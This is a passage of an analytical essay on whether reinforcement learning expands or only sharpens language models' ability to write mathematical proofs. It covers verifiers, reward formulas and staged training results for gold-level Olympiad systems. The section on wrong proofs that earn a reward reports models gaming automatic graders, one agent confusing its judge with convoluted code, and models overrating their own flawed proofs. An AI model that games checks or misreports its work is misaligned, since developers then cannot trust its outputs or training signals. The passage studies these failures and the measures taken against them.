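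P(E | gold) / P(S | gold) = [P(gold | E) / P(gold | S)] × [P(E) / P(S)].

Only the likelihood ratio, in the first bracket, can change how confident someone is in either hypothesis. Under both hypotheses, we would expect a system that writes sound proofs of moderately hard problems, so the ratio should be close to 1. If a gold score had a probability of 50 percent under E and 40 percent under S, someone who began undecided would then be only 56 percent confident in E.

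The result being surprising does not change this. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reproduces Alexander Wei's recollection that in 2021 he forecast a score of 30 percent by July 2025 on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers. A gold medal was clearly far beyond what he expected then. But probabilities of 5 percent under E and 4 percent under S would give the same ratio as before.

Harder problems could have separated the hypotheses better. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* warned that some results might generate hype without telling anyone much that was new, and afterwards Epoch AI concluded that this had happened. AI systems had already solved problems that Evan Chen rated harder than the five solved at the 2025 IMO. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024, and Google announced in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved a USAMO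 problem rated 30. Problem 6 was so hard that failing it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Epoch AI thinks the real advance was in reliability. Sharpening predicts this, but a model with expanded capabilities would also be reliable on problems of this difficulty.

The sample is also tiny. If we treat the six problems as random draws from a larger set, five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 36 to 99.6 percent. The second company's result adds little evidence, because both systems solved the same five of the six problems.

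The problems were new, so neither system could have memorised their solutions, but a new problem can resemble many published ones. Problem 3 asks about functions that satisfy a divisibility condition, and Epoch AI notes that the obvious approach, substituting prime numbers, solves it. That approach appears many times on Olympiad forums, and so in the training data of a model pretrained on them. This makes a gold score more likely under S, since the base model probably had the pieces of the proof. On Problem 1, both systems used paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen's solution covers in a sentence. Epoch AI guesses that they only needed more thinking time to find this workaround. New training could also have taught them to persist with it.

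### The missing test

A direct test would compare the same base model before and after reinforcement learning, on problems written after its training data ended. Both versions would get the same number of attempts and the same search program. Experimenters would work equally hard on the prompts for each, since the best prompt for a base model probably includes worked proofs that the trained model doesn't need. Graders would mark the proofs without knowing which version wrote them. A third version, lightly fine-tuned on perhaps 20 published proofs, would test whether the base model needs only a little training to write proofs.

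If each version checks its own drafts in the search program, the trained one may score higher because it checks better, even if its drafts are no better. One run should use the same outside verifier for both versions, and another should let each do its own checking. If the base model catches up with the trained one when both use the outside verifier, training mainly improved checking. If it stays behind even with many more attempts, expansion becomes much more likely.

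The main difficulty is that correct proofs are rare. Suppose the base model succeeds on a problem at the rate in the 40-step example, and the experimenters collect 5,000 of its proofs. On average, 0.66 of these will be correct, and about half the time none will be. If an excellent verifier accepts every correct proof and only 1 percent of bad ones, it will still accept about 50 bad proofs. About 98.7 percent of the accepted proofs will then be wrong, so counting them would greatly overstate the base model's ability.

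Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had people check solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. They found that 28 percent were wrong on problems where two attempts were enough to get an accepted solution, and 49 percent were wrong on problems that took five to eight attempts. Two language models given the same task marked only 24.4 and 12.6 percent wrong in the harder group, so replacing the human graders with models would miss many of the wrong solutions.

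More sampling does not help, because it adds false acceptances as fast as correct proofs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that this limits the accuracy of a system that samples until something passes, however much computation it uses. In its programming experiments, weaker models also wrote more programs that passed the basic tests but failed stricter ones. A shared verifier could therefore still favour the base model. Computer-checked proofs avoid false acceptances, but they would also require the base model to know a language like Lean, which is a different skill.

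Repeated checking does not remove errors that every check shares, and majority voting can let more wrong answers through. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which 60 percent of wrong answers each have a three-in-four chance of passing a verifier's check, while the others rarely pass. A single check lets through 47 percent of the wrong answers, but a majority vote over many checks lets through 60 percent.

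People would therefore have to read every accepted proof. Reading the fifty or so false acceptances that 5,000 attempts produce per problem is manageable, but 5,000 attempts are too few. By the rule that Wang and colleagues use, ruling out a success rate of 1 in 7,500 takes about 22,500 failed attempts, which would produce about 225 false acceptances. A test with 30 problems would need 675,000 proofs from the base model alone, and people would have to reject about 6,750 bad ones. If two graders each spent half an hour on each proof, that would take 6,750 hours of expert work, or nearly four years for one person. Real verifiers also reject some sound proofs, so the true numbers would be higher. Wen and colleagues made far fewer attempts per problem and still used a model as their judge, because checking so much long reasoning by hand was prohibitively difficult.

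Dividing a known proof into parts would allow a test with fewer and shorter samples. In the 40-step example, experimenters could ask the base model for the first ten steps from scratch, and separately give it the correct proof up to step 10, 20 or 30 and ask for the next ten. It would succeed on each part about 10.7 percent of the time, so a thousand attempts at each part would yield about 107 correct continuations and only nine false acceptances. Multiplying the four success rates would recover the 1-in-7,500 figure fairly accurately, with 4,000 short samples instead of 22,500 long ones. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they measured each operation separately, and the correlation between the product of the step rates and success on whole chains ranged from 0.69 to 0.96.

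This method would overstate the base model's ability, because a correct beginning reveals the approach and, as Sinha and colleagues found, models make fewer errors when their earlier steps contain none. A failure would therefore be more informative. If the base model could not continue the proof past a certain point in a thousand attempts, even after being shown everything before it, the next step would be a good candidate for something the model lacked. Experimenters could then check whether the trained model finds that step.

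## How reinforcement learning can reward a proof that has no answer to check

The time it takes to read proofs is an even bigger obstacle in training than in testing. When Moshkov and colleagues trained a model to write proofs, each update of its weights used 2,048 attempts. At half an hour per proof, one person would need more than 1,000 hours to grade the attempts for one update. Developers therefore need an automatic reward for proofs.

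Most of the studies that found only sharpening used rewards for final answers, whereas both companies described training that went beyond final answers. This difference matters to the dispute because an answer reward strengthens guessing along with proving. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem with a numerical answer, and four reach the right number but only one of those has a sound argument. With an answer reward, GRPO gives all four an advantage of about +1.7. If the reward instead depends on an accurate check of the proof, the sound attempt gets about +3.9 and the three lucky ones get −0.26, the same as the attempts that got the number wrong. Studies that used answer rewards therefore cannot show what happens when training rewards only sound arguments.

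Nobody outside OpenAI and Google DeepMind knows what rewards the two companies used in 2025. In April 2026, *QED-Nano* described the training behind the proprietary gold-level systems as largely undisclosed. Epoch AI's second-hand report that Google used AlphaProof to generate training data does not describe a reward. The methods below come from groups that published theirs, and they show what either company could have done.

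### Training a verifier

The fullest published method is in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, four months after the Olympiad. DeepSeek first trained a verifier to grade proofs, then used its grades to train a model to write proofs. The resulting system also reached gold level on the 2025 problems.

The team collected 17,503 contest problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website where people discuss competition mathematics. They favoured olympiads, team selection tests, and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs. Its first drafts tended to be short and full of errors, so the team had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then graded a random sample on a three-point scale:

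- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof whose overall logic is sound but which has minor errors or leaves out details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

Reinforcement learning trained the verifier to match these grades without seeing a reference solution. For each proof, the verifier wrote a critique listing any flaws and then gave a score s′. If the expert's grade was s, the verifier earned

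1 − |s′ − s|,

or nothing if its response did not follow the required format.

Under this reward, the verifier could get full marks for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the flaw it cited. The experts therefore graded some of the critiques too, and the team used those grades to train a "meta-verifier", a model that checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with a critique rated zero earned nothing. On held-out proofs, the average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced those ratings, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than writing more accurate critiques.

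A separate experiment supports the idea more directly. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to check university-level proofs and tested it on 94 held-out proofs that experts had graded. Before training, the model rejected 51.6 percent of the invalid proofs. Rewarding only the verdict raised this to 67.3 percent, and rewarding the explanation as well raised it to 72.1 percent. In both cases, the share of valid proofs it accepted fell by about ten percentage points.

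### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The simplest way to train the proof writer would be to use the verifier's grade as the reward. But Shao and colleagues noticed that when a model had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the task. Each response contains a proof Y and a critique Z of that proof, which ends in a score s′. The reward is

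R = R_format (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z),

R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta.

R_Y is the verifier's grade s for the proof, and R_meta is the quality of the critique. R_format is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise.

A half-correct proof has s = 0.5. If the critique accurately describes the flaw and its score is 0.5, then R_Z = 1 and the reward is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.62. If the critique is worthless and the score is full marks, then R_meta = 0, R_Z = 0 and the reward is 0.38. The table shows the other main cases.

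| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) | Accurate, gives 1 | 1.00 |
| Half-correct (0.5) | Accurate, gives 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Half-correct (0.5) | Worthless, gives 1 | 0.38 |
| Wrong (0) | Accurate, gives 0 | 0.24 |
| Wrong (0) | Gives 1 | 0.00 |

A better proof with a dishonest self-assessment still gets a higher reward than a hopeless proof with an honest one, so the model cannot do well just by admitting that its proof is flawed. Its best strategy is to look for flaws and fix them before finishing the response.

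As a side effect, the formula also lets the model learn from a group in which every proof is wrong. Under GRPO, a plain right-or-wrong reward would teach it nothing from such a group. With this formula, if 4 of 16 wrong proofs come with an accurate self-assessment and the other 12 with a claim of full marks, the four earn 0.24 and the rest earn 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the small size of the reward makes no difference, and the four get an advantage of about +1.7, as large as if they had been correct proofs. This teaches the model to recognise failure. OpenAI's model also recognised that it had no solution to Problem 6, and a reward of this kind could produce that behaviour, though other rewards could too.

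Moshkov and colleagues used the same design for Nvidia's model but set the two weights to 1 and 0, which removes self-assessment from the reward. Their system still reached the gold threshold in 2026, so rewarding self-assessment does not seem essential. This evidence is inconclusive, however, because the system also included a model the team had fine-tuned on solutions with self-assessments.

### Replacing the human graders

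As the proof writer improves, its errors become subtler, and the verifier needs new graded examples to keep up. Shao and colleagues first had the new proofs graded by experts who could see the verifier's critiques, then automated the grading. The verifier analyses each proof many times. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw, and a majority vote decides whether the flaw is real. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a real flaw, the proof gets 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human annotation. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figure.

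The procedure works because it repeats the analysis. If a single analysis has a 20 percent chance of finding a certain flaw, 16 independent analyses will find it at least once with probability 1 − 0.8^16, or about 97 percent. Training on the result can then teach the verifier to find such flaws in one analysis. But if the verifier cannot detect a certain kind of error, all 16 analyses miss it, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept the error.

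*ProofVerifier* (2026) uses labels that several different language models agree on and has people audit those labels, which cut the annotation work more than twelvefold. Different models are less likely to miss the same errors than repeated runs of one model.

### Rubrics

A proof is easier to grade with a description of what it should contain. *QED-Nano* used Gemini 3 Pro to write a marking scheme for each training problem, similar to those IMO coordinators use. The scheme for one problem about a sequence gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that the sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it repeats. It also lists claims that earn no points and errors that limit the total. A fairly small model, GPT-OSS-20B, then marked each attempt out of seven during training.

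Marking proofs out of seven gives partial credit, so GRPO can learn from a group of attempts even when none is a complete proof. But the marking scheme requires a known solution before training begins, and a scheme based on one solution may undervalue a correct proof that takes a different approach. DeepSeek's verifier needs no reference solution, so it could in principle grade proofs of problems that nobody has solved.

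### The likelihood of a known proof

Another approach needs no grader. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, start from a problem x and a known proof a*. The model writes a line of reasoning c, and its reward is

log π(a* | x, c),

the logarithm of the probability that the model would write the known proof after that reasoning. Reasoning that makes the known proof easier to predict earns more. The method also trains the model directly to predict the proof, so it combines reinforcement learning with imitation. If the model writes no reasoning first, only the imitation remains, and the method becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

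The logarithm matters for long texts because their probabilities are practically zero. If the model gives each token of a 1,000-token proof a probability of 0.90, the whole proof has a probability of about 10^−46. If a helpful line of reasoning raises the probability per token to 0.91, the probability of the whole proof rises only to about 10^−41. Its natural logarithm rises from −105 to −94, a difference that training can use.

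This reward does not require the model to ever write a correct proof, because one is supplied with the problem. But the results so far are modest. On a set of mathematical proofs, Tang and colleagues' method raised the likelihood of known proofs more than supervised fine-tuning did, which isn't the same as writing new correct proofs. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that log-probability rewards matched supervised fine-tuning on long proofs but did not beat it, and that other probability-based rewards did much worse.

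If either company used a method like this, its results would be weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because much of the new information would have come from the proofs in the training set. Google DeepMind could have used its corpus of high-quality solutions in such a method, to help write rubrics, or as examples for the model to imitate.

### Formal proof in Lean

When training uses Lean to check proofs, an invalid proof never earns a reward. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof learned this way, and the company published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems into Lean. A second model then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement, and every success made it better at solving harder problems. Searching for disproofs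 helps because a bad translation can easily turn a true statement into a false one, and the model can still learn from disproving it.

AlphaProof continued to train during the 2024 contest. It generated variations of each contest problem and learned from those it could prove, until it found a full solution to the original. Easier variations can provide a first success when all direct attempts at the original fail.

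Lean can also show where a failed proof went wrong. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, scored every command in a proof. In a failed proof, the commands before the first error get one score, and that error and everything after it get another. The model can therefore learn from a group of attempts in which no proof succeeds. With 64 attempts per problem, this raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 56.7 to 59.2 percent on MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, but not on ProofNet, a set of university-level ones, where it scored 19.1 percent before and 19.0 after. The gains may be small partly because Lean accepts any correct step, even one that brings the proof no closer to its goal.

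Rewards for formal proofs do not necessarily explain the 2025 results, because both companies' models wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. A model can train on Lean and prose together, or learn from prose versions of formal proofs, but neither company has said that its gold-medal model did either.

### Wrong proofs that earn a reward

A verifier that reads prose makes mistakes. Kong and colleagues had experts grade 888 model-written proofs and then tested how well models available by July 2026 could judge them. The table gives percentages. In the last column, a rejection counts only if the model also adequately explained what was wrong.

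| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |

Even the best of these models accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs. The proofs came from university mathematics and were harder to judge than average, because the team had kept those on which repeated checks disagreed. Error rates on ordinary Olympiad attempts are probably lower. Training helps a good deal. The team's own verifier, trained on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, accepted 79.4 percent of the valid proofs in the held-out set and rejected 85.0 percent of the invalid ones, under a rule that all eight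 checks must agree. The figures for GPT-5.5 on the same set were 63.2 and 80.0 percent. The held-out proofs were new to the trained verifier, but it may have seen other proofs of the same problems.

A model that writes proofs well may not check them well. On 31 problems that Kong and colleagues used for both tasks, models that wrote better proofs were usually better at rejecting invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78 across 11 models). But GPT-5.5, the best writer, rejected nearly half of the valid proofs. In most of its wrong rejections across the full set, it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error.

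Random errors of this kind slow training down but need not send it in the wrong direction. By the same algebra that Wen and colleagues applied to answers, sound proofs gain probability as long as the verifier passes them more often than it passes unsound ones. The danger comes from a particular kind of unsound proof that the verifier likes. Suppose that 5 percent of attempts are sound and pass 80 percent of the time, 5 percent are wrong but persuasive and pass 95 percent of the time, and the remaining 90 percent are plainly wrong and pass 20 percent of the time. In a large group, GRPO gives these average advantages:

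- sound proofs: +1.2
- persuasive wrong proofs: +1.5
- plainly wrong proofs: −0.15

The model gets better at proving and even better at persuading. The average reward rises throughout, so the training curve gives no warning.

Models do find such weaknesses. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models trained on automatically checked reasoning tasks satisfied the checker without doing the intended reasoning. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent trained on everyday computer tasks learned to fill its output with increasingly complicated code, which confused the judging model into giving it passing marks. An extra check on the style of the output stopped this. For proofs, *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used the finished DeepSeekMath-V2 to grade and reward a smaller model's work. To keep the smaller model from earning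 rewards by confusing the grader, a filter replaced any response containing stray formatting codes or severe repetition with a harmless default answer before grading.

A filter that catches strange text can still miss a well-written false argument. *QED-Nano* reports that an experienced evaluator read a sample of the model's proofs and found no clear sign that it was exploiting the grader. The evaluator disagreed sharply with the automatic grader on one proof, a long calculation for Problem 2 of the 2025 Olympiad that contained an algebraic error. The result is reassuring, but that grader was Gemini 3 Pro, which graded the final tests. The model would have had more opportunity to learn the weaknesses of GPT-OSS-20B, which graded it during training.

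The same faulty argument can also mislead different systems. The invalid proof that passed all 24 checks in Nvidia's test wrongly assumed that columns could be rearranged without changing the problem. The model that Li and colleagues trained made a similar mistake on Problem 6 of the 2025 Olympiad. Both teams had fine-tuned models on text written by DeepSeek's models, so the systems may have inherited the same weakness, or the mistake may just be easy to make.

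Stricter verification can also reject many correct proofs. When Moshkov and colleagues required all 16 checks by two specialist models to be favourable, the panel accepted only 1.1 percent of the wrong proofs but rejected 81.3 percent of the correct ones. When they required only 14, it rejected 59.4 percent of the correct proofs but accepted 17.0 percent of the wrong ones. A jury of other language models decided which proofs were correct. In training with a pass-or-fail reward, a correct proof that the panel rejects gets the same score as nonsense, and if it was the only correct proof in its group, the model learns nothing from it. A panel that works well for deciding when to stop a search could therefore be a poor source of rewards.

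### Training still depends on good attempts

A proof reward changes which attempts training strengthens, but it can only score attempts the model makes. The teams that published their methods all selected problems with this in mind. Moshkov and colleagues kept the 9,597 problems their model solved in one, two or three of four attempts, as judged by another model. Li and colleagues removed problems that were too hard or too easy for theirs. *QED-Nano* made 16 attempts at each remaining problem because that left only 2 to 3 percent of the problems without a successful attempt.

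Li and colleagues also reused rare successes. If exactly one of a model's eight attempts at a problem earned the proof reward, they stored that attempt and replayed it in later updates until the model could solve the problem in at least four fresh attempts. Replay had not helped in Chen, He and Zhao's experiments with answer rewards, where many successes came from bad reasoning. Li and colleagues argue that a success under a proof reward is more likely to contain reasoning worth repeating. When most attempts at a problem failed, they gave the model some of the failed proofs and asked it to find and repair the errors. A model that could not write the proof from scratch might still manage the repair, which would give it a success to learn from.

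Such methods make expansion more plausible than the answer-reward studies suggest. With partial credit, training can move a model from hopeless attempts to half-correct ones and then to a complete proof, even if the base model would almost never have written the complete proof. But the model has to reach each stage in some attempt before the reward can reinforce it. If a proof depends on one idea that the model never produces, and every attempt without that idea gets the same mark, then even with a perfect verifier there is no better attempt for training to reinforce.

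Accurate grading does not prevent narrowing either, as He and colleagues found with Lean. During one pass through 9,600 training theorems, with 32 attempts at each, the untrained model proved 7,707 and the model being trained with ordinary GRPO proved 7,860. A version that gave extra reward to unlikely proofs and made two updates per batch proved 8,065. Lean checked the proofs in all three cases, so the larger gain came from how the training used successful proofs. To judge whether OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models had learned to prove more theorems or only to prove the same ones more reliably, one would need to know their training algorithms as well as their proof rewards.

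## What openly documented gold-level systems show about each training stage

Since November 2025, several other groups have published the training algorithms and rewards for their gold-level systems. Some also scored their models after each stage of training. These scores are the closest available substitute for the missing test, which would compare one base model's proofs before and after reinforcement learning. They are imperfect because the earliest model anyone graded had already been through post-training, and most of the groups also trained on proofs by stronger models.

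### SU-01, one stage after another

Li and colleagues published the fullest breakdown in May 2026. Their model, SU-01, has 30 billion parameters. They started from P1-30B-A3B, a model that already had post-training for competition physics and was good at problems with short answers. They then took four steps:

1. They fine-tuned it on 338,000 examples by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The examples included solutions, checks of solutions and repairs, none longer than 8,192 tokens.
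2. They ran 96 steps of reinforcement learning with an answer reward, on 8,967 problems.
3. They ran 104 more steps with a proof reward, using DeepSeekMath-V2 as the grader.
4. They put the finished model into Huang and Yang's pipeline of drafting, checking and repair.

The table gives percentage scores. AnswerBench has 400 Olympiad problems with short answers. The other two columns are the basic and advanced halves of IMO-ProofBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the proofs.

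| | AnswerBench | ProofBench-Basic | ProofBench-Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2 | 33.8 | 6.2 |
| After fine-tuning | 59.8 | 57.6 | 14.8 |
| After answer-reward training | 77.2 | 76.7 | 25.2 |
| After proof-reward training | 77.5 | 77.1 | 38.1 |
| With search | not given | 91.0 | 49.5 |

The advanced half is worth 210 points. The starting model earned 13, and the four steps added 18, 22, 27 and 24. The two kinds of reinforcement learning supplied 49 of the 91 points gained, which is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve proof-writing a lot. The split would probably differ if the steps came in another order, because each step built on the ones before it. Dang and colleagues' search more than quadrupled DeepSeek-V3.2's score on the same problems without any training, so search might have accounted for a larger share if Li and colleagues had also tried it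 on the starting model.

Fine-tuning more than doubled the advanced score but lowered the AnswerBench score by 9.4 points. A general improvement in mathematics would have raised both, so the model had probably learned how to write and check a proof rather than how to solve harder problems. Some of the fall resulted from incidental details of the training method. In trial runs on other data, Li and colleagues changed only the order of the examples. The AnswerBench score was 55.8 when each pass began with the examples the model predicted least well, 39.5 in random order, and 24.3 when each pass began with those it predicted best. The next stage therefore started with a weakened model, and more than half of its 17.4-point gain on AnswerBench only recovered the points lost in fine-tuning.

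The answer-reward stage also raised the basic proof score by 19 percentage points, although nothing in that stage rewarded proofs. This is evidence against the idea that answer rewards only teach models to guess. Once a model habitually writes full arguments, getting better at finding answers seems to improve its proofs too. Longer responses are another possible cause. The fine-tuning examples stopped at 8,192 tokens, whereas reinforcement learning allowed responses of up to 160,000, and the finished model's first drafts on the 2026 USAMO had a median length of 106,000. A model that has learned to think for ten times as long uses more test-time compute, even in a single attempt.

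Training with the proof reward left the basic score almost unchanged but added 27 points on the advanced half, equivalent to about four complete proofs. This is the clearest published sign that a proof reward can do something an answer reward does not. But the same stage also added 16,287 new problems, practice at repairing failed proofs, and replay of rare successes. Li and colleagues report no control run that used answer rewards for the extra 104 steps. The grades came from a much larger model trained on experts' judgments, so the smaller model was also learning the grader's standards.

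SU-01 ended up slightly ahead of its teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, on the advanced half. The teacher scored 34.3 percent, while SU-01 scored 14.8 percent after imitating it and 38.1 percent after reinforcement learning. The final lead is only eight points out of 210, but imitation alone didn't produce the result. It remains unclear whether the training expanded or sharpened the model's abilities, because every score before the last row comes from direct attempts and so resembles pass@1, which would rise either way.

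On the 2025 Olympiad, SU-01 scored 21 points without search, enough for bronze, and 35 with it. Without search, it earned 1, 7, 1, 6, 6 and 0 points on the six problems, so most of the gain came from completing Problems 1 and 3. On the 2026 USAMO, search raised the total from 15 to 35, matching the best score among 340 human contestants. An automatic grader marked the attempts made without search. Three gold medallists marked the proofs found with search, and Li and colleagues kept the lowest of the three marks. Automatic graders tend to be generous, so the true gains from search may be larger.

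These results favour the search view, since the trained model alone was well short of gold. The search was also extensive, with up to ten runs per problem and up to 30 rounds of checking and repair in each run. At the median lengths Li and colleagues report, the full search would take more than 30 million tokens per problem. They did not report the same search with the starting model, so their results cannot show whether the training was needed.

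### One Nvidia model with two kinds of training

Moshkov and colleagues ran the same search around a model before and after training. Their system scored 30 points at the 2026 Olympiad, one above the gold line. This is the most trustworthy score in this group of systems because official graders awarded it. However, it does not show how much each training stage contributed, because three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote drafts for every problem.

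The useful comparison uses their 30 development problems, worth 210 points in total. They trained two specialists separately, each starting from the model's general release. One learned by imitating 414,890 examples from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 70 percent of which were checks of proofs or reviews of such checks. The other was trained by reinforcement learning with a proof reward. Each version then ran its own search, writing, checking and repairing its proofs without help from the others. A jury of models from other companies scored the results. The table gives cumulative points and, in brackets, the number of problems with an accepted proof.

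| | General release | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement-trained | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 34 (5) | 70 (10) | 47 (7) | 91 (13) |
| Round 2 | 72 (12) | 98 (14) | 82 (12) | 160 (23) |
| Round 4 | 114 (18) | 126 (18) | 137 (20) | 167 (24) |
| Round 8 | 145 (23) | 147 (21) | 152 (23) | 167 (25) |
| Final, with the best unaccepted proofs | 162 | 165 | 180 | 188 |

In the first round, imitation appears to have helped more than reinforcement learning, adding 36 points against 13. But the rows for rounds 1 to 8 count only proofs that the model itself accepted, which required at least 60 valid checks, all favourable. A model that checks strictly can therefore score low even if its drafts are good.

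Moshkov and colleagues also compared the specialists' first-round drafts under a common, looser rule, with eight checks by the reinforcement-trained version. That version then had proofs accepted for 13 problems, and the jury gave them 87 of a possible 91 points, so most of the proofs that the stricter rule had rejected were sound. When the best-ranked draft for every problem counted, the reinforcement-trained version scored 135 points and the fine-tuned one 127, whereas the fine-tuned one had led 70 to 47 in the original first-round scores. The common checker may have favoured drafts in its own style, and the drafts also came from a more varied set of prompts, but the original scores are a poor guide to which specialist wrote better proofs.

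The final scores are a fairer comparison because they include the best unaccepted proof for each unsolved problem. The reinforcement-trained version finished 18 points ahead of the general release, but this lead is probably inflated by how Moshkov and colleagues chose the problems. They used a preliminary run of the general release, and ten of the 30 problems were ones it had failed to solve in that run. A model with different strengths, even if no better overall, would be expected to do better on those ten. These results therefore suggest that reinforcement learning made a real but modest contribution on top of search.

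### More attempts, or a different model?

If reinforcement learning mainly makes existing solutions more likely, extra attempts by the trained model should soon stop finding new ones. Moshkov and colleagues tested this with the first-round drafts, using the looser acceptance rule:

| Drafts per problem | Tokens (billions) | Problems with an accepted proof | Points for the best-ranked drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
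| 128 reinforcement-trained | 0.76 | 13 | 135 |
| 256 reinforcement-trained | 1.59 | 14 | 139 |
| 128 fine-tuned | 1.60 | 11 | 127 |
| 128 reinforcement-trained + 64 fine-tuned | 1.55 | 15 | 159 |
| 128 reinforcement-trained + 128 fine-tuned | 2.36 | 18 | 159 |
| 128 reinforcement-trained + 128 general | 1.06 | 13 | 140 |

Doubling the reinforcement-trained version's attempts added one accepted problem. Adding 64 drafts by the fine-tuned version used about the same number of tokens and raised the score by 24 points. The fine-tuned version solved five problems that the reinforcement-trained version had missed in 128 attempts, and another 128 attempts solved only one of the five. This fits the finding that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve. But the reinforcement-trained version also solved seven problems that the fine-tuned version missed, so each kind of training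 made it possible to solve some problems that the other did not.

A model that fails a problem in 256 attempts may still be able to solve it, so these failures show only that sound proofs were uncommon. By the 3/n rule, 256 failures put the success rate below about 1.2 percent. But in Nvidia's audit of its checkers, described below, the checker used here rejected 64 percent of correct proofs. If it rejected the same share in these attempts, the 256 failures would be equivalent to only about 92, and the limit would rise to 3.3 percent.

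The last row of the table is relevant to the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. In 128 drafts, the starting model produced no accepted proof for any problem that the reinforcement-trained version had not also solved. If training had removed many solutions from the model's range, some of them should have appeared in those drafts. This is mild evidence that reinforcement learning with a proof reward need not narrow a model's range. However, 128 attempts may be too few for the starting model to overtake the trained one, and the starting model was a finished general-purpose model, not a base model.

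The choice of training problems limited what reinforcement learning could add directly. The training set held only problems that the general release solved in one to three of four tries, so a problem that it solves with probability p enters the set with probability

1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴.

This is 87.5 percent for p = 0.5, but 3.9 percent for p = 0.01 and 0.4 percent for p = 0.001. The model therefore practised almost entirely on problems it could already solve fairly often. Such training suits sharpening. If the model also learned to solve problems it could not solve before, that ability must have carried over from easier ones, as it did in Zhang, Neubig and Yue's arithmetic experiments.

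Both kinds of training also increased the number of tokens the model generated. For 128 drafts per problem, the general release used about 0.3 billion tokens, the reinforcement-trained version 0.76 billion and the fine-tuned version 1.6 billion. At equal numbers of attempts, the two specialized versions therefore used about 2.5 and 5 times as much computation as the general release. Some of their apparent gain from training comes from this extra test-time compute, as may also be true for SU-01.

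A separate trial strengthens the case for search. In Nvidia's collection of 200 newly written problems, the general release had no accepted proof for 51 after the first round. By round 10 of repair, it had accepted proofs for 44 of them. The model accepted proofs using its own checks, so some of the 44 may be wrong. Moshkov and colleagues also traced later successes back to their first-round drafts. In 44 percent of these cases, a quick screening based on three checks per draft would have discarded the original draft, yet human reviewers found 13 of the 14 proofs that grew from those drafts fully correct. The search evidently built sound proofs from drafts that looked unpromising, which could not have been done by only selecting among finished drafts.

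### How often the checkers were wrong

Each version in these comparisons judged its own work, so better checking could raise a version's score even if its drafts did not improve. The audit measures checking separately, because all three versions judged the same 300 proofs. Its published rates imply that the jury considered 123 of the proofs correct and 177 incorrect, and the last column of the table is calculated from these counts. All figures in the table are percentages.

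| Checkers and favourable votes required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Accepted proofs that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release, 8 of 8 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 63 |
| Reinforcement-trained, 8 of 8 | 12.4 | 64.2 | 67 |
| Fine-tuned, 8 of 8 | 4.5 | 69.1 | 83 |
| Both specialists, 16 of 16 | 1.1 | 81.3 | 92 |
| Both specialists, 14 of 16 | 17.0 | 59.4 | 63 |
| Both specialists, 12 of 16 | 25.4 | 30.9 | 65 |
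| All three versions, 24 of 24 | 1.1 | 82.9 | 91 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much stricter at checking proofs but barely better at telling correct proofs from wrong ones. It accepted fewer than half as many correct proofs as the general release, and the share of its accepted proofs that were correct rose only from 63 to 67 percent. Imitation raised that share to 83 percent. This is not surprising, since reinforcement learning had rewarded writing proofs, while most of the imitation examples were about checking them. The difference between the two versions is uncertain because their 95 percent intervals for wrong acceptances overlap, running from 4.7 to 20.4 percent for the reinforcement-trained version and from 0.6 to 9.0 percent for the imitation-trained one.

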